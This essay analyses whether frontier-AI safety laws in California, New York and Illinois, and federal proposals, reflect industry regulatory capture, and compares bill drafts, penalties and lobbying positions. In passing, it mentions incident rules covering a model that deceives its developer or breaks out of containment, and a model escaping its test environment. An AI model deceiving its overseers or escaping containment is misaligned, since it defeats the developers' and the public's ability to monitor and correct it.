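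The largest amounts were for elections, not for lobbying on a particular bill. Leading the Future, a super PAC, had more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other business leaders, according to San Francisco Public Press. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it helps. The same article reports that the group raised $50 million late in 2025. The two figures are compatible if the larger one includes pledges or money from other periods.

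Leading the Future tried to defeat Bores when he ran for Congress. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored RAISE in the state senate, said the group's opposition to Bores was "focused solely and wholly" on the AI bill. The campaign could have discouraged other legislators from pursuing similar bills, but only a small part of the group's money could have gone to one congressional race. Brockman's donation shows that one of OpenAI's most senior people was helping to pay for a campaign against state AI laws, but he donated as an individual, so it does not establish OpenAI's position on RAISE.

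Meta created its California super PAC in August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, but the $65 million was for later elections. It is therefore fairer to compare it with Anthropic's $20 million donation in February 2026, which was also for elections, than with Anthropic's $200,000. On that measure, Meta spent more than three times as much.

Hochul also raised money from both sides of the RAISE dispute. Bores co-hosted the October fundraiser, attended by AI experts and software engineers, while his bill awaited her signature. Hochul later went to San Francisco to raise money with help from Ron Conway, a principal backer of Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC. These events don't prove that a donation changed the bill.

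### Testing the charge against the positions

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Google opposed it unless legislators amended it, and Meta criticized it. If the bill had protected incumbents as a group, most of them should have supported it or at least stayed quiet. OpenAI's and Google's positions are especially hard to explain as regulatory capture, because both companies sold closed models and already had safety frameworks. They stood to gain if the bill discouraged open-weight releases or turned their own methods into law. If they expected those gains, they evidently thought the bill's drawbacks would outweigh them.

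This evidence is good but weaker than a simple count of companies suggests, because the companies' positions were not fully independent. They belonged to some of the same associations and may have repeated the same arguments. A company could also publicly oppose a bill it privately wanted, but it would be strange to hire lobbyists against that bill and risk a veto.

Andreessen Horowitz claimed both that SB 1047 would benefit "big tech" and that "nearly every major developer and investor" had concerns about it. Both claims can be true, because a large company may oppose a law that would cost a startup proportionally more. Large companies' opposition is evidence that they didn't want SB 1047 as protection, but it doesn't settle whether the bill would have hurt newcomers more.

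SB 53 is a weaker test because most incumbents took no public position on it. They may have stayed silent because they expected small costs, were still negotiating, or didn't want to be seen opposing a safety bill.

A company may oppose a strict state bill because it hopes for weaker federal rules. In its letter on SB 1047, OpenAI named three federal bills that it supported. One would have given the US AI Safety Institute a firmer legal basis, one would have widened access to computing for research, and the third dealt with AI education. OpenAI may have sincerely preferred national rules, but none of these bills would have imposed duties on it comparable to SB 1047's.

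Critics often cite Sam Altman's May 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee as evidence that OpenAI wanted regulation to protect it from competitors. Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. Licensing is the kind of control over entry that Stigler described, and Fortune reports that many people were suspicious of Altman's request. He also told the senators that he didn't want to slow down smaller startups or open-source developers, but a license requirement at the frontier could still have kept out a startup trying to catch up with OpenAI.

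Fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Lovely (2024), in *The Nation*, accused AI's leaders of wanting regulation only until someone tries to regulate them. That accusation counts against the claim that they wanted SB 1047 for their own benefit. But OpenAI could still have wanted protection from competitors. SB 1047 would have exposed it to lawsuits without giving it a license that others lacked, so a company looking for protection might well have rejected the bill.

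Altman had also changed his public position by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. His 2023 testimony is therefore evidence of what he asked Congress for at the time, not evidence that OpenAI wanted any of the three state bills, none of which created a license.

Anthropic was an incumbent that supported SB 53, so the general opposition of large companies to SB 1047 does not disprove Sacks's accusation against it. SB 53 probably cost Anthropic less than it cost Meta or xAI, and a reputation for safety may also help Anthropic sell to banks, hospitals and governments.

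However, if the cost advantage had been the main reason Anthropic supported SB 53, OpenAI and Google should have wanted the bill too, since their practices were similar. Neither endorsed it. Anthropic's different view of the risk explains the split better.

Clark called Sacks's accusation "perplexing". He said Anthropic had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted, and that the company would prefer a single federal standard. He compared disclosure rules to labels on food and medicine. The comparison is fair for SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish information, but it doesn't address the fixed-cost argument, since a small food company also pays more per item to print labels.

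Amodei replied to the criticism in a public statement on October 21, 2025. He wrote that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that harming them would make no sense for the company. He noted that SB 53 exempted companies with under $500 million in annual revenue from most requirements, and said Anthropic had supported the exemption and proposed an early version of it.

His first argument applies to startups that build products on Anthropic's models, because Anthropic loses revenue if they fail, but not to a new laboratory training its own frontier model, which would compete with Anthropic for customers. His second argument does cover the new laboratory, which would have only the lower tier's duties until its revenue grew.

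The public record offers little support for Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the states' laws. Advocacy groups sponsored both California bills. Anthropic gave SB 1047 only hesitant support, endorsed SB 53 a few days before it passed, and took no official position on RAISE when the legislature voted. People with financial ties to Anthropic did fund groups that wanted such laws, and the company may have had more influence in private than these dates suggest, but that would be a different claim and much harder to prove.

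Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of small companies, yet Transformer reports that both owned stakes in OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz wrote in its letter that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms. An investor with stakes in so many companies benefits when either large or small ones avoid regulatory costs, so its opposition doesn't show which kind it expected a bill to hurt more.

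The firm may still have been right about any new laboratories in its portfolio that had enough money for a frontier training run but little revenue. Transformer names Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, as a likely example under RAISE. Safe Superintelligence appears to have taken no public position on any of the three bills, so the public case for laboratories like it came mostly from their investors.

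## How the bills changed before they became law

Legislators weakened all three bills between the early drafts and the final texts. They also made a few clauses stricter, and some of the cuts helped new laboratories more than they helped Google. Comparing the drafts shows what changed, but rarely who asked for it.

### SB 1047 after the Senate vote

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, as well as models expected to be about as capable as one trained with that much computing in 2024. Because algorithms improve, cheaper and cheaper models would have met this second test. Wiener then dropped the capability test and required that the computing also cost more than $100 million.

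In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi blamed industry lobbyists and false claims about the bill, but didn't identify anyone who had asked for this change. The change did little for the largest companies, whose models thezvi expected to soon cost far more than $100 million. It mainly helped developers with less money. Jack Clark of Anthropic had roughly estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million. At that price, a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

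thezvi thought smaller developers hardly needed this help, because the draft had an exemption for any model whose developer could give reasonable assurance that it lacked hazardous capabilities. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then eliminated the exemption, which left the cost condition as a small developer's main protection.

Wiener's amendments also helped open-weight developers, including Meta. They made a company responsible for a model it fine-tuned if it used more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. thezvi had feared that the earlier draft might make whoever published a model liable for unrelated models that others later built on it.

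The bill also became stricter in places. The committee added yearly outside audits starting in 2028, and the final text moved the start up to 2026. Legislators made these changes while business associations and several large companies were lobbying against the bill, so the industry evidently had limited control over the text.

### What Anthropic asked for

The best-documented requests from a large company are Anthropic's. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic proposed replacing "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. The state would hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, but let them decide how to prevent them. A comment in *Re Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called this idea particularly concerning. An obvious objection is that no penalty can undo a catastrophe, and a company may be unable to pay for the damage.

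Wiener announced his response on August 15. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* quotes him saying the amendments did "not reflect 100% of the changes requested by Anthropic" but addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), the amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division, the proposed regulator, and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. Some of the division's powers moved to the Government Operations Agency, which could set binding requirements for auditors. Anthropic complained about this in its August letter to Newsom, though it had won much of what it wanted.

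The August amendments also lowered the standard developers had to meet. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reports that developers now had to take "reasonable care" to prevent harm, the usual standard in negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models wouldn't cause it. This change and the removal of the perjury clause helped every covered developer, large or small. A new exemption for anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an open model mostly helped startups.

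Removing the Frontier Model Division from the bill is hard to reconcile with a plan for regulatory capture, because an incumbent can capture a specialized agency more easily than a legislature. Anthropic, which had objected to the division's guidance, welcomed the change. The company may have feared that the agency would be clumsy or that a competitor would have more influence there, but it was not trying to preserve a regulator it could use against startups.

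In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a supporter of the bill who was then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, attributed the changes to "productive conversations" with industry, academics and open-source developers. The concessions won over few opponents. Meta declined to discuss them with the Los Angeles Times. In a letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the bill had become more flexible and clearer, but still saw substantial problems with it. OpenAI announced its opposition two days after the letter, and Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

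### SB 53 between July and September 2025

In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made SB 53 stricter for large companies while exempting small ones. According to the committee's analysis, its amendments would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. Developers would also have had to disclose whether they could shut down their models in an emergency. To protect startups, the committee limited all of the bill's duties to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

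By September 11, the bill was much weaker. The committee's analysis from that day lists thirteen ways legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. They also barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let companies send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, instead of publishing those assessments.

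The definition of a reportable incident also became much narrower. The July draft counted any unauthorized access to a model's weights, but the September text counted it only if it resulted in death or bodily injury. Loss of control over a model no longer counted if it damaged only property.

The definition of catastrophic risk became broader. In July, it required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In September, the threshold for deaths or serious injuries fell to 50, although the harm had to come from a single incident and no longer from a longer course of conduct.

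The effect of the September changes depended on a developer's revenue:

| Revenue of a developer with a frontier model | Before the September amendments | After them |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | No duties | Short report, incident reporting and employee protections |
| $200 million | All duties, audits from 2030, penalty up to $10 million | The same light duties as at $20 million; no such penalty |
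| $20 billion | All duties, audits from 2030, penalty up to $10 million | Framework and full reports; no audits; penalty up to $1 million |

The company with $200 million in revenue gained the most relative to its size. The old maximum penalty would have been 5 percent of its annual revenue, compared with 0.05 percent of the largest company's. The smallest company was slightly worse off, because legislators replaced its complete exemption with the lower tier of duties. This was the only one of these changes to add to a newcomer's burden. The analysis describes the lower tier as keeping basic transparency rules for every frontier developer, and doesn't attribute it to any company.

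Committee staff wrote the phrase "opposition concerns," which is good evidence that opponents influenced the bill. The opponents then on record were mostly trade associations. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations thanked Wiener for recent improvements to the bill but still objected to its special whistleblower rules. They also asked legislators to state that a developer had no duties for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified. That change would have helped open-weight developers.

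Anthropic also took part. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes a statement, apparently from Anthropic, saying it was proud to have worked with Wiener "to help bring industry to the table". Amodei has said the company proposed an early version of the revenue exemption. If so, the only specific change Anthropic is known to have suggested spared its smaller competitors.

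### RAISE before the legislature's vote

The RAISE Act lost some of its strictest provisions before legislators passed it in June 2025. The New York State Senate's March draft required yearly outside audits, protected employees who reported dangers, and voided contracts that shifted liability to users. Legislators had removed all three provisions by June, before Hochul's amendments.

Legislators also removed a provision that would have burdened newcomers directly. It would have required a company training its first covered model to write and publish a safety protocol before training began, even though the company wasn't yet a "large developer". After the change, the first protocol was due only before deployment.

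The change in penalties had the opposite effect. In March, the maximum was 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing to train all its frontier models, and 15 percent for later violations. The version that passed, also from the New York State Senate, replaced these with $10 million and $30 million. The two methods give the same maximum for a developer that has spent $200 million:

5% × $200 million = $10 million

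15% × $200 million = $30 million

For a developer with one $139 million training run, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have risen 44 percent, from $6.95 million under the March draft to $10 million under the June text. For a developer that had spent $2 billion, it would have fallen from $100 million to $10 million.

This change comes closest, of all those made to the three bills, to what a critic of regulatory capture would expect, because it reduced the largest developers' exposure and raised a newcomer's. But nobody appears to have recorded who asked for it, and a fixed amount is simpler to enforce because the state doesn't need to know what a company spent on training. The figures mattered little in practice, since Hochul's amendments replaced them in March 2026, about a week after the original act was due to take effect.

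### Hochul's conditions

Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after securing an agreement to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* quotes the terms in her signing memorandum. Developers would publish frameworks with standardized criteria and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. The state would create an office to receive the reports. If someone else had modified a model, its original developer could explain in an incident report that it had limited knowledge of what happened.

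The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole original article, ended the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also left out the sentence about modified models, which would have mattered most to open-weight developers. Hochul called these changes "clarifications", and the quoted passage doesn't mention the ban or the size of the penalties. The Assembly passed the amendments on March 11, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, and Hochul signed them on March 27.

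Removing the ban was a large concession. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised RAISE in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) because it required reasonable safeguards and would give the public recourse against companies that failed to provide them. The Future of Privacy Forum listed the ban under "strict liability" in its *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). That term normally means liability without fault, so it overstates how harsh the ban was, since the state would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable. But a company that followed its own safety protocol perfectly could still have been liable, which can't happen under a law that only requires companies to publish a framework and follow it.

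The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amendments also dropped the original act's limits on a developer's responsibility for harm done by other people. Losing this protection made little difference to developers once the law no longer prohibited risky releases.

New York's law stayed stricter than California's in some respects. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators replaced much of the text but kept several important provisions. These included the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations, although Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million. The amendments added the ownership filing and the fee for large frontier developers.

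### The San Francisco Public Press investigation

The San Francisco Public Press made the most detailed claim that industry wrote its preferences into both laws. Its reporter Jason Winshell compared New York's amendments with SB 53 in early 2026, before the state approved them, and interviewed Andrew Gounardes, the act's sponsor in the state senate. He found that the "industry-friendly provisions" carried over from California's law to New York's were about 95 percent identical to the original text.

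That figure covers only the provisions taken from California, not the whole act. The article doesn't explain how Winshell measured the match, and passages selected because they came from California would naturally resemble California's law. The figure is good evidence that New York copied California, which nobody disputes, but it isn't evidence of who asked New York to do so.

Most of the article's other claims hold up against the texts, but some go too far:

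| Claim | Comparison with the texts |
|---|---|
| The amendments run to 455 lines, more than twice the original act | Correct; the original has 219 |
| Twelve copied lines narrowed the definition of an incident | Correct |
| Maximum penalties fell by 90 percent | Correct |
| Companies must report only after deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses | Nearly correct; a model that deceives its developer can also count, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
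| The original act required unconditional reports of stolen weights | Overstated; the theft had to provide demonstrable evidence of increased risk |
| The amended act targets only companies with over $500 million in revenue | True of its penalties, but smaller frontier developers have some duties |
| The two laws are nearly indistinguishable in effect | Overstated; New York has a shorter deadline and a filing requirement, and California protects employees |

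*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, understates the amendments. It lists only three changes: the revenue threshold, the lower penalties and the delay to 2027. It leaves out the repeal of the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

The investigation could not establish who requested or drafted California's late changes. Wiener did not answer Winshell's request for records of his contacts with industry, and legislative officials declined to release them. California's legislative open-records law exempts lawmakers' correspondence. In New York, the governor and legislators negotiate chapter amendments without disclosing the details. The unreleased California records might show that OpenAI or Google supplied text, or that Wiener's staff were guessing what Newsom would sign.

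Gounardes's account is therefore the best evidence about New York. He said that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view". He also said he felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" (venture capitalists) and named Andreessen Horowitz. He had sponsored the original act, so he had reason to blame outsiders for its dilution, but he had also taken part in the negotiations. Neither statement implicates Anthropic, the company Sacks accused. The investors Gounardes blamed were lobbying against the act, which they had argued would hurt startups.

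### Compromise and harmonization

The sponsors and governors described the changes as reasonable compromises. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* presented SB 53 as enacting the recommendations of the expert group Newsom had appointed after his veto. Much of the bill does follow them, including its transparency rules and incident reports. But the recommendations can't explain two of the changes. Legislators removed the audits, which the committee had noted matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The final bill also used thresholds based on a company's size, which the group had warned against.

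Fear of another veto probably explains some of the narrowing. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, and Wiener could reasonably have decided that a modest law was better than none. Industry may still have had influence, because the companies were also lobbying the governor, but legislators wouldn't have needed a company to tell them which clauses might prompt a veto.

The main justification for New York's amendments was consistency with California's law. Morrison Foerster expects them to make it somewhat easier to comply with both laws, and a developer can now use largely the same framework in both states. That saves every covered company a fixed cost, and the saving is proportionally larger for smaller companies. Newsom boasted in January 2026 that New York had "adopted our approach".

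Hochul may also have wanted to protect the law from a federal challenge. Eight days before she signed the act, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, partly on the ground that states' rules conflicted. A law that matched California's would be harder to challenge on that ground.

Consistency with California's law explains the shared definitions and reports better than it explains why New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases. New York could have adopted California's framework and kept the ban, because a company could have obeyed both laws at once. New York did keep its own reporting deadline. Gounardes called the result a pragmatic compromise and said he hoped to strengthen the law later.

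### Who gained from the changes

| Who gained | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the largest developers | No major change | No duties for their models below 10^26 operations; internal risk assessments confidential | Fixed penalties in June 2025; distillation clause removed in 2026 |
| Mainly smaller developers | $100 million condition; exemption for cheaper fine-tuning | Revenue threshold raised to $500 million | No protocol before a first training run; revenue test in place of a spending test |
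| Both | Reasonable care; no Frontier Model Division; no perjury clause | No audits; fewer reportable incidents; lower penalties; no local rules | No audits; no ban on risky releases; fewer reportable incidents; lower penalties |

Many of the most important changes helped both the largest companies and smaller covered developers. The largest companies probably gained the most in dollars, since they had the most models to audit and the most to lose from a delayed release. Small covered developers gained more relative to their revenue, because an audit costs money even if a company earns little.

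The record supports the claim that the industry got the laws weakened, most clearly in California, where the committee wrote that legislators were answering their opponents. But it fits poorly with a plan to burden newcomers. A company with that aim would have tried to keep the audits, which it could afford more easily than a new laboratory, and to keep the revenue threshold at $100 million. Raising the threshold to $500 million exempted AI companies with a few hundred million dollars in sales from the full duties, and those companies were the ones most likely to become serious competitors.

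The incumbents might have wanted to burden these competitors but failed to persuade legislators, or they might have cared more about their own savings. The withheld records could show that a company opposed the higher threshold. Of the requests already public, the closest to such opposition is the trade associations' objection to basing the rules on a developer's size, and legislators rejected it.

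## Later bills that large developers backed or drafted

In 2026, large developers began proposing their own AI safety laws. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic and other safety advocates had until then campaigned for modest measures, such as transparency laws, because these "felt like all that was possible". Companies still ask for what they think legislators will accept, so even the newer proposals are an imperfect guide to what they want. Illinois has enacted one of these bills, but the federal ones are still proposals.

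### Audits in Illinois and California

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026, after the state House passed it 110 to 0, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers the same companies as the California and New York laws. (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists an extra condition for New York's law, $100 million in computing costs, but that condition comes from the original RAISE Act.) It also imposes similar duties, which LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists as a published safety framework, transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents.

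The new duty, which starts in 2028, requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent firm every year to audit its compliance. A company that crosses the threshold later has 90 days to hire one. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first American law to require such audits of large AI developers.

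OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to Carahsoft, a software vendor. Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* also reports OpenAI's support, along with opposition from trade groups. A company trying to burden smaller rivals might want an audit requirement, because the cost of an audit is largely fixed. If an audit cost $2 million, it would take 0.4 percent of revenue from a company just above the threshold and 0.01 percent from one with $20 billion in revenue. But companies below the threshold don't need an audit, and losing 0.4 percent of revenue is unlikely to drive a company out of the business.

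OpenAI may have liked the Illinois law because it feared something stricter. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that when Massachusetts considered a bill, Anthropic praised the state Senate's version, while OpenAI objected and suggested a requirement like Illinois's. OpenAI's position fits the theory that companies accept weak rules to avoid strong ones, but the theory doesn't explain why Anthropic took the stricter side.

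Two California bills introduced in 2025 took different approaches to auditing. Senate Bill 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defense against some lawsuits. Dean Ball had proposed a similar idea as an alternative to a central regulator. Assembly Bill 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and meet standards of independence. As introduced, neither bill required startups to buy an audit. SB 813 could still have put startups at a disadvantage, because those that couldn't afford certification would have faced lawsuits without the defense their larger competitors had.

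### The FRONTIER Act

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan House bill on frontier models, on Thursday, July 23, 2026, according to the official history in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) and Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Some commentators give other dates. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* gives a Tuesday, and thezvi once dated the proposal to June, probably referring to a broader discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes that 269-page draft.

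The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers by both revenue and spending, counted over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration and fees |
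| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier |

Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said in Obernolte's release that the bill covered only a "handful of companies" and not startups. Nearly all startups would fall outside it, but the bill is harder than SB 53 on a well-funded new laboratory. Under SB 53, a laboratory that had trained a frontier model, spent $1.5 billion over three years and earned $60 million would have only the lower tier's duties, because its annual revenue would be far below $500 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would need a framework, a yearly audit and a current registration, without which it could not legally develop or operate a frontier model. It would have 90 days to comply after crossing the threshold, a grace period that SB 53 lacks.

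The FRONTIER Act's penalties are also harsher for small developers than SB 53's civil penalties, which apply only to large ones. The Act allows up to $1 million per violation against any frontier developer and counts each day as a separate violation. A laboratory with $5 million in annual revenue that published a report ten days late could face a penalty of up to $10 million. A court would probably impose much less, but the laboratory's lawyers would have to plan for the risk. More events would also count as incidents, because the bill includes any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, even if nobody gets hurt.

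The bill addresses Ball's worry that a fixed threshold will gradually catch smaller companies. A Commerce Department official could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, and would have to review them at least every two years. The power to raise them could matter soon, because Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

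As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. That would displace most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. SB 53's employee protections would probably survive because they fall outside those areas. The federal bill has no equivalent protections for whistleblowers, an omission that Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized. On November 19, Trahan released a summary, but not yet the text, of a revision that would let state laws stand if they are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

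*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that on December 1, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticized the bill for blocking state laws for three years, but that limit was in the earlier June draft. The preemption clause in the July bill has no end date, which makes it stricter than the version he criticized.

On the same panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses the most. For the frontier laws, though, large developers would get most of the savings from a single national rule.

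### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic set out its own federal proposal in June 2026. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Governments could block models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and fines would rise with the developer's worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

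By September, Anthropic was showing a few congressional offices a draft bill based on these ideas, and a copy reached the press. Safety advocates immediately attacked the draft. thezvi, who collected their reactions, described it as similar to the FRONTIER Act but with stronger transparency rules, weaker enforcement and broader preemption. Nathan Calvin, who had helped sponsor SB 53, thought passing it would leave the public less protected than existing law does.

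Calvin was angriest about the combination of two provisions. One appeared to bar states, including their courts, from suspending a dangerous model. The other let the federal government stop one only if the Commerce Department showed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and explained why no alternative would prevent the harm. A court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer.

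Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, was less harsh, crediting Anthropic with proposing a "pretty reasonable" bill. He thought some of its rules on auditors' access were better than the FRONTIER Act's. But the draft gave federal officials almost no power to write detailed rules, and it didn't require auditors to be licensed. Bullock expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least troublesome audit. Alex Bores pointed out that Anthropic had broken the condition it set in June, since the draft would displace state laws that were stronger in some respects.

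Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement that thezvi quotes. He said the draft put the June proposal into legislative language at the request of federal policymakers and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He argued that preemption should be narrow, even "scalpel-like", and said the draft preserved state laws on whistleblowers and children as well as ordinary liability. He added that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left the states free to regulate.

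Cimino said Anthropic would rewrite the preemption clause to leave states a larger role in setting standards for evaluators and ensuring that developers can shut down their models. He conceded that the standard for blocking a model must not be so high that it is never met, and said Anthropic was looking for ways to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. He also defended the draft against the criticism that it ignored the summer's incidents, noting that it would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model and would require a report when a model broke out of containment. thezvi accepted the point about internal use but still thought the draft was weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act.

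The critics' complaints are hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic wanted to keep out competitors. Without licensing, audits would be cheaper for every developer, and a weak power to block models protects a newcomer as much as Anthropic. The draft better fits the theory that companies use weak rules to displace stronger ones, particularly because it combined modest enforcement with broad preemption.

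Fear of the executive branch is another plausible explanation, and Bullock raised it himself. Earlier in the year, the Trump administration had sent Anthropic an export control directive that led the company to take two of its models offline for everyone. After that, Anthropic might sincerely want strict safety rules and still not trust a politician with the power to shut down its models.

Anthropic may also have had enough influence to hold up a separate Senate bill. Newsquawk relayed a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had delayed an agreement among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The delay is little evidence of Anthropic's aims, because the company could have thought the bill either too strict or too weak.

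### Amodei's principles and the cartel argument

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposed five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a pace of development that matches progress on safety. It rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

The details go well beyond the September draft. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that government agencies or licensed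 outsiders would run the tests, that states could pass stricter laws, and that companies would stay liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's September draft | Amodei's November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the very largest | Continuing auditor without a license | Government or licensed testers; embedded evaluators |
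| Power to stop a model | Commerce Department, by emergency order | Commerce Department, through a court | Government, under set conditions |
| Limit on pace | None | None | Waiting period; capability tied to safeguards |
| State laws | Displaced in three areas | Displaced more broadly | Stricter laws allowed |

Within about two months, Anthropic's chief executive had moved toward the critics on licensing and state law. The criticism may have persuaded him, but the politics had also changed. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Stanton expected them to be more willing to regulate AI (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Some still found the principles too weak. Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

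Conservatives made nearly the opposite criticism. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, written after Amodei's first essay on pacing in September, argued that an agreed pace would let the leading companies, which currently lose money in the race to build better models, cut that spending without fear that a rival would overtake them. The article likened the plan to the industrial cartels that the US government encouraged during the Great Depression, and to railroads that wanted published rates so that none could secretly undercut the others.

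The comparison to a cartel has some merit. In a cartel, competitors hold back together and need a way to catch anyone who cheats. Under Amodei's plan, companies would hold back on development, and the embedded evaluators would notice if one didn't. He also asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some conversations about safety. A waiver that covered only warnings about a model that had escaped its test environment would do little harm to competition, but an agreement about when each company trains its next model would restrict competition directly, even if everyone involved cared only about safety. A pace set by law would make such an agreement less necessary, and in September Amodei called regulation the most effective way to slow development.

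The plan lacks other features of a cartel. Companies could still cut their prices, and the waiting period would not stop them from selling a new model. Whether it protected the leaders would depend on who else had to wait. Suppose a leading company takes 180 days to build each generation of models and the rule adds the full 90 days, for a total of 270. An exempt rival that starts one generation behind still takes 180 days, so it catches up after 540 days, when it has built three more generations and the leader has built two. If the rule covers the rival too, it stays one generation behind, and the gap grows from 180 days to 270.

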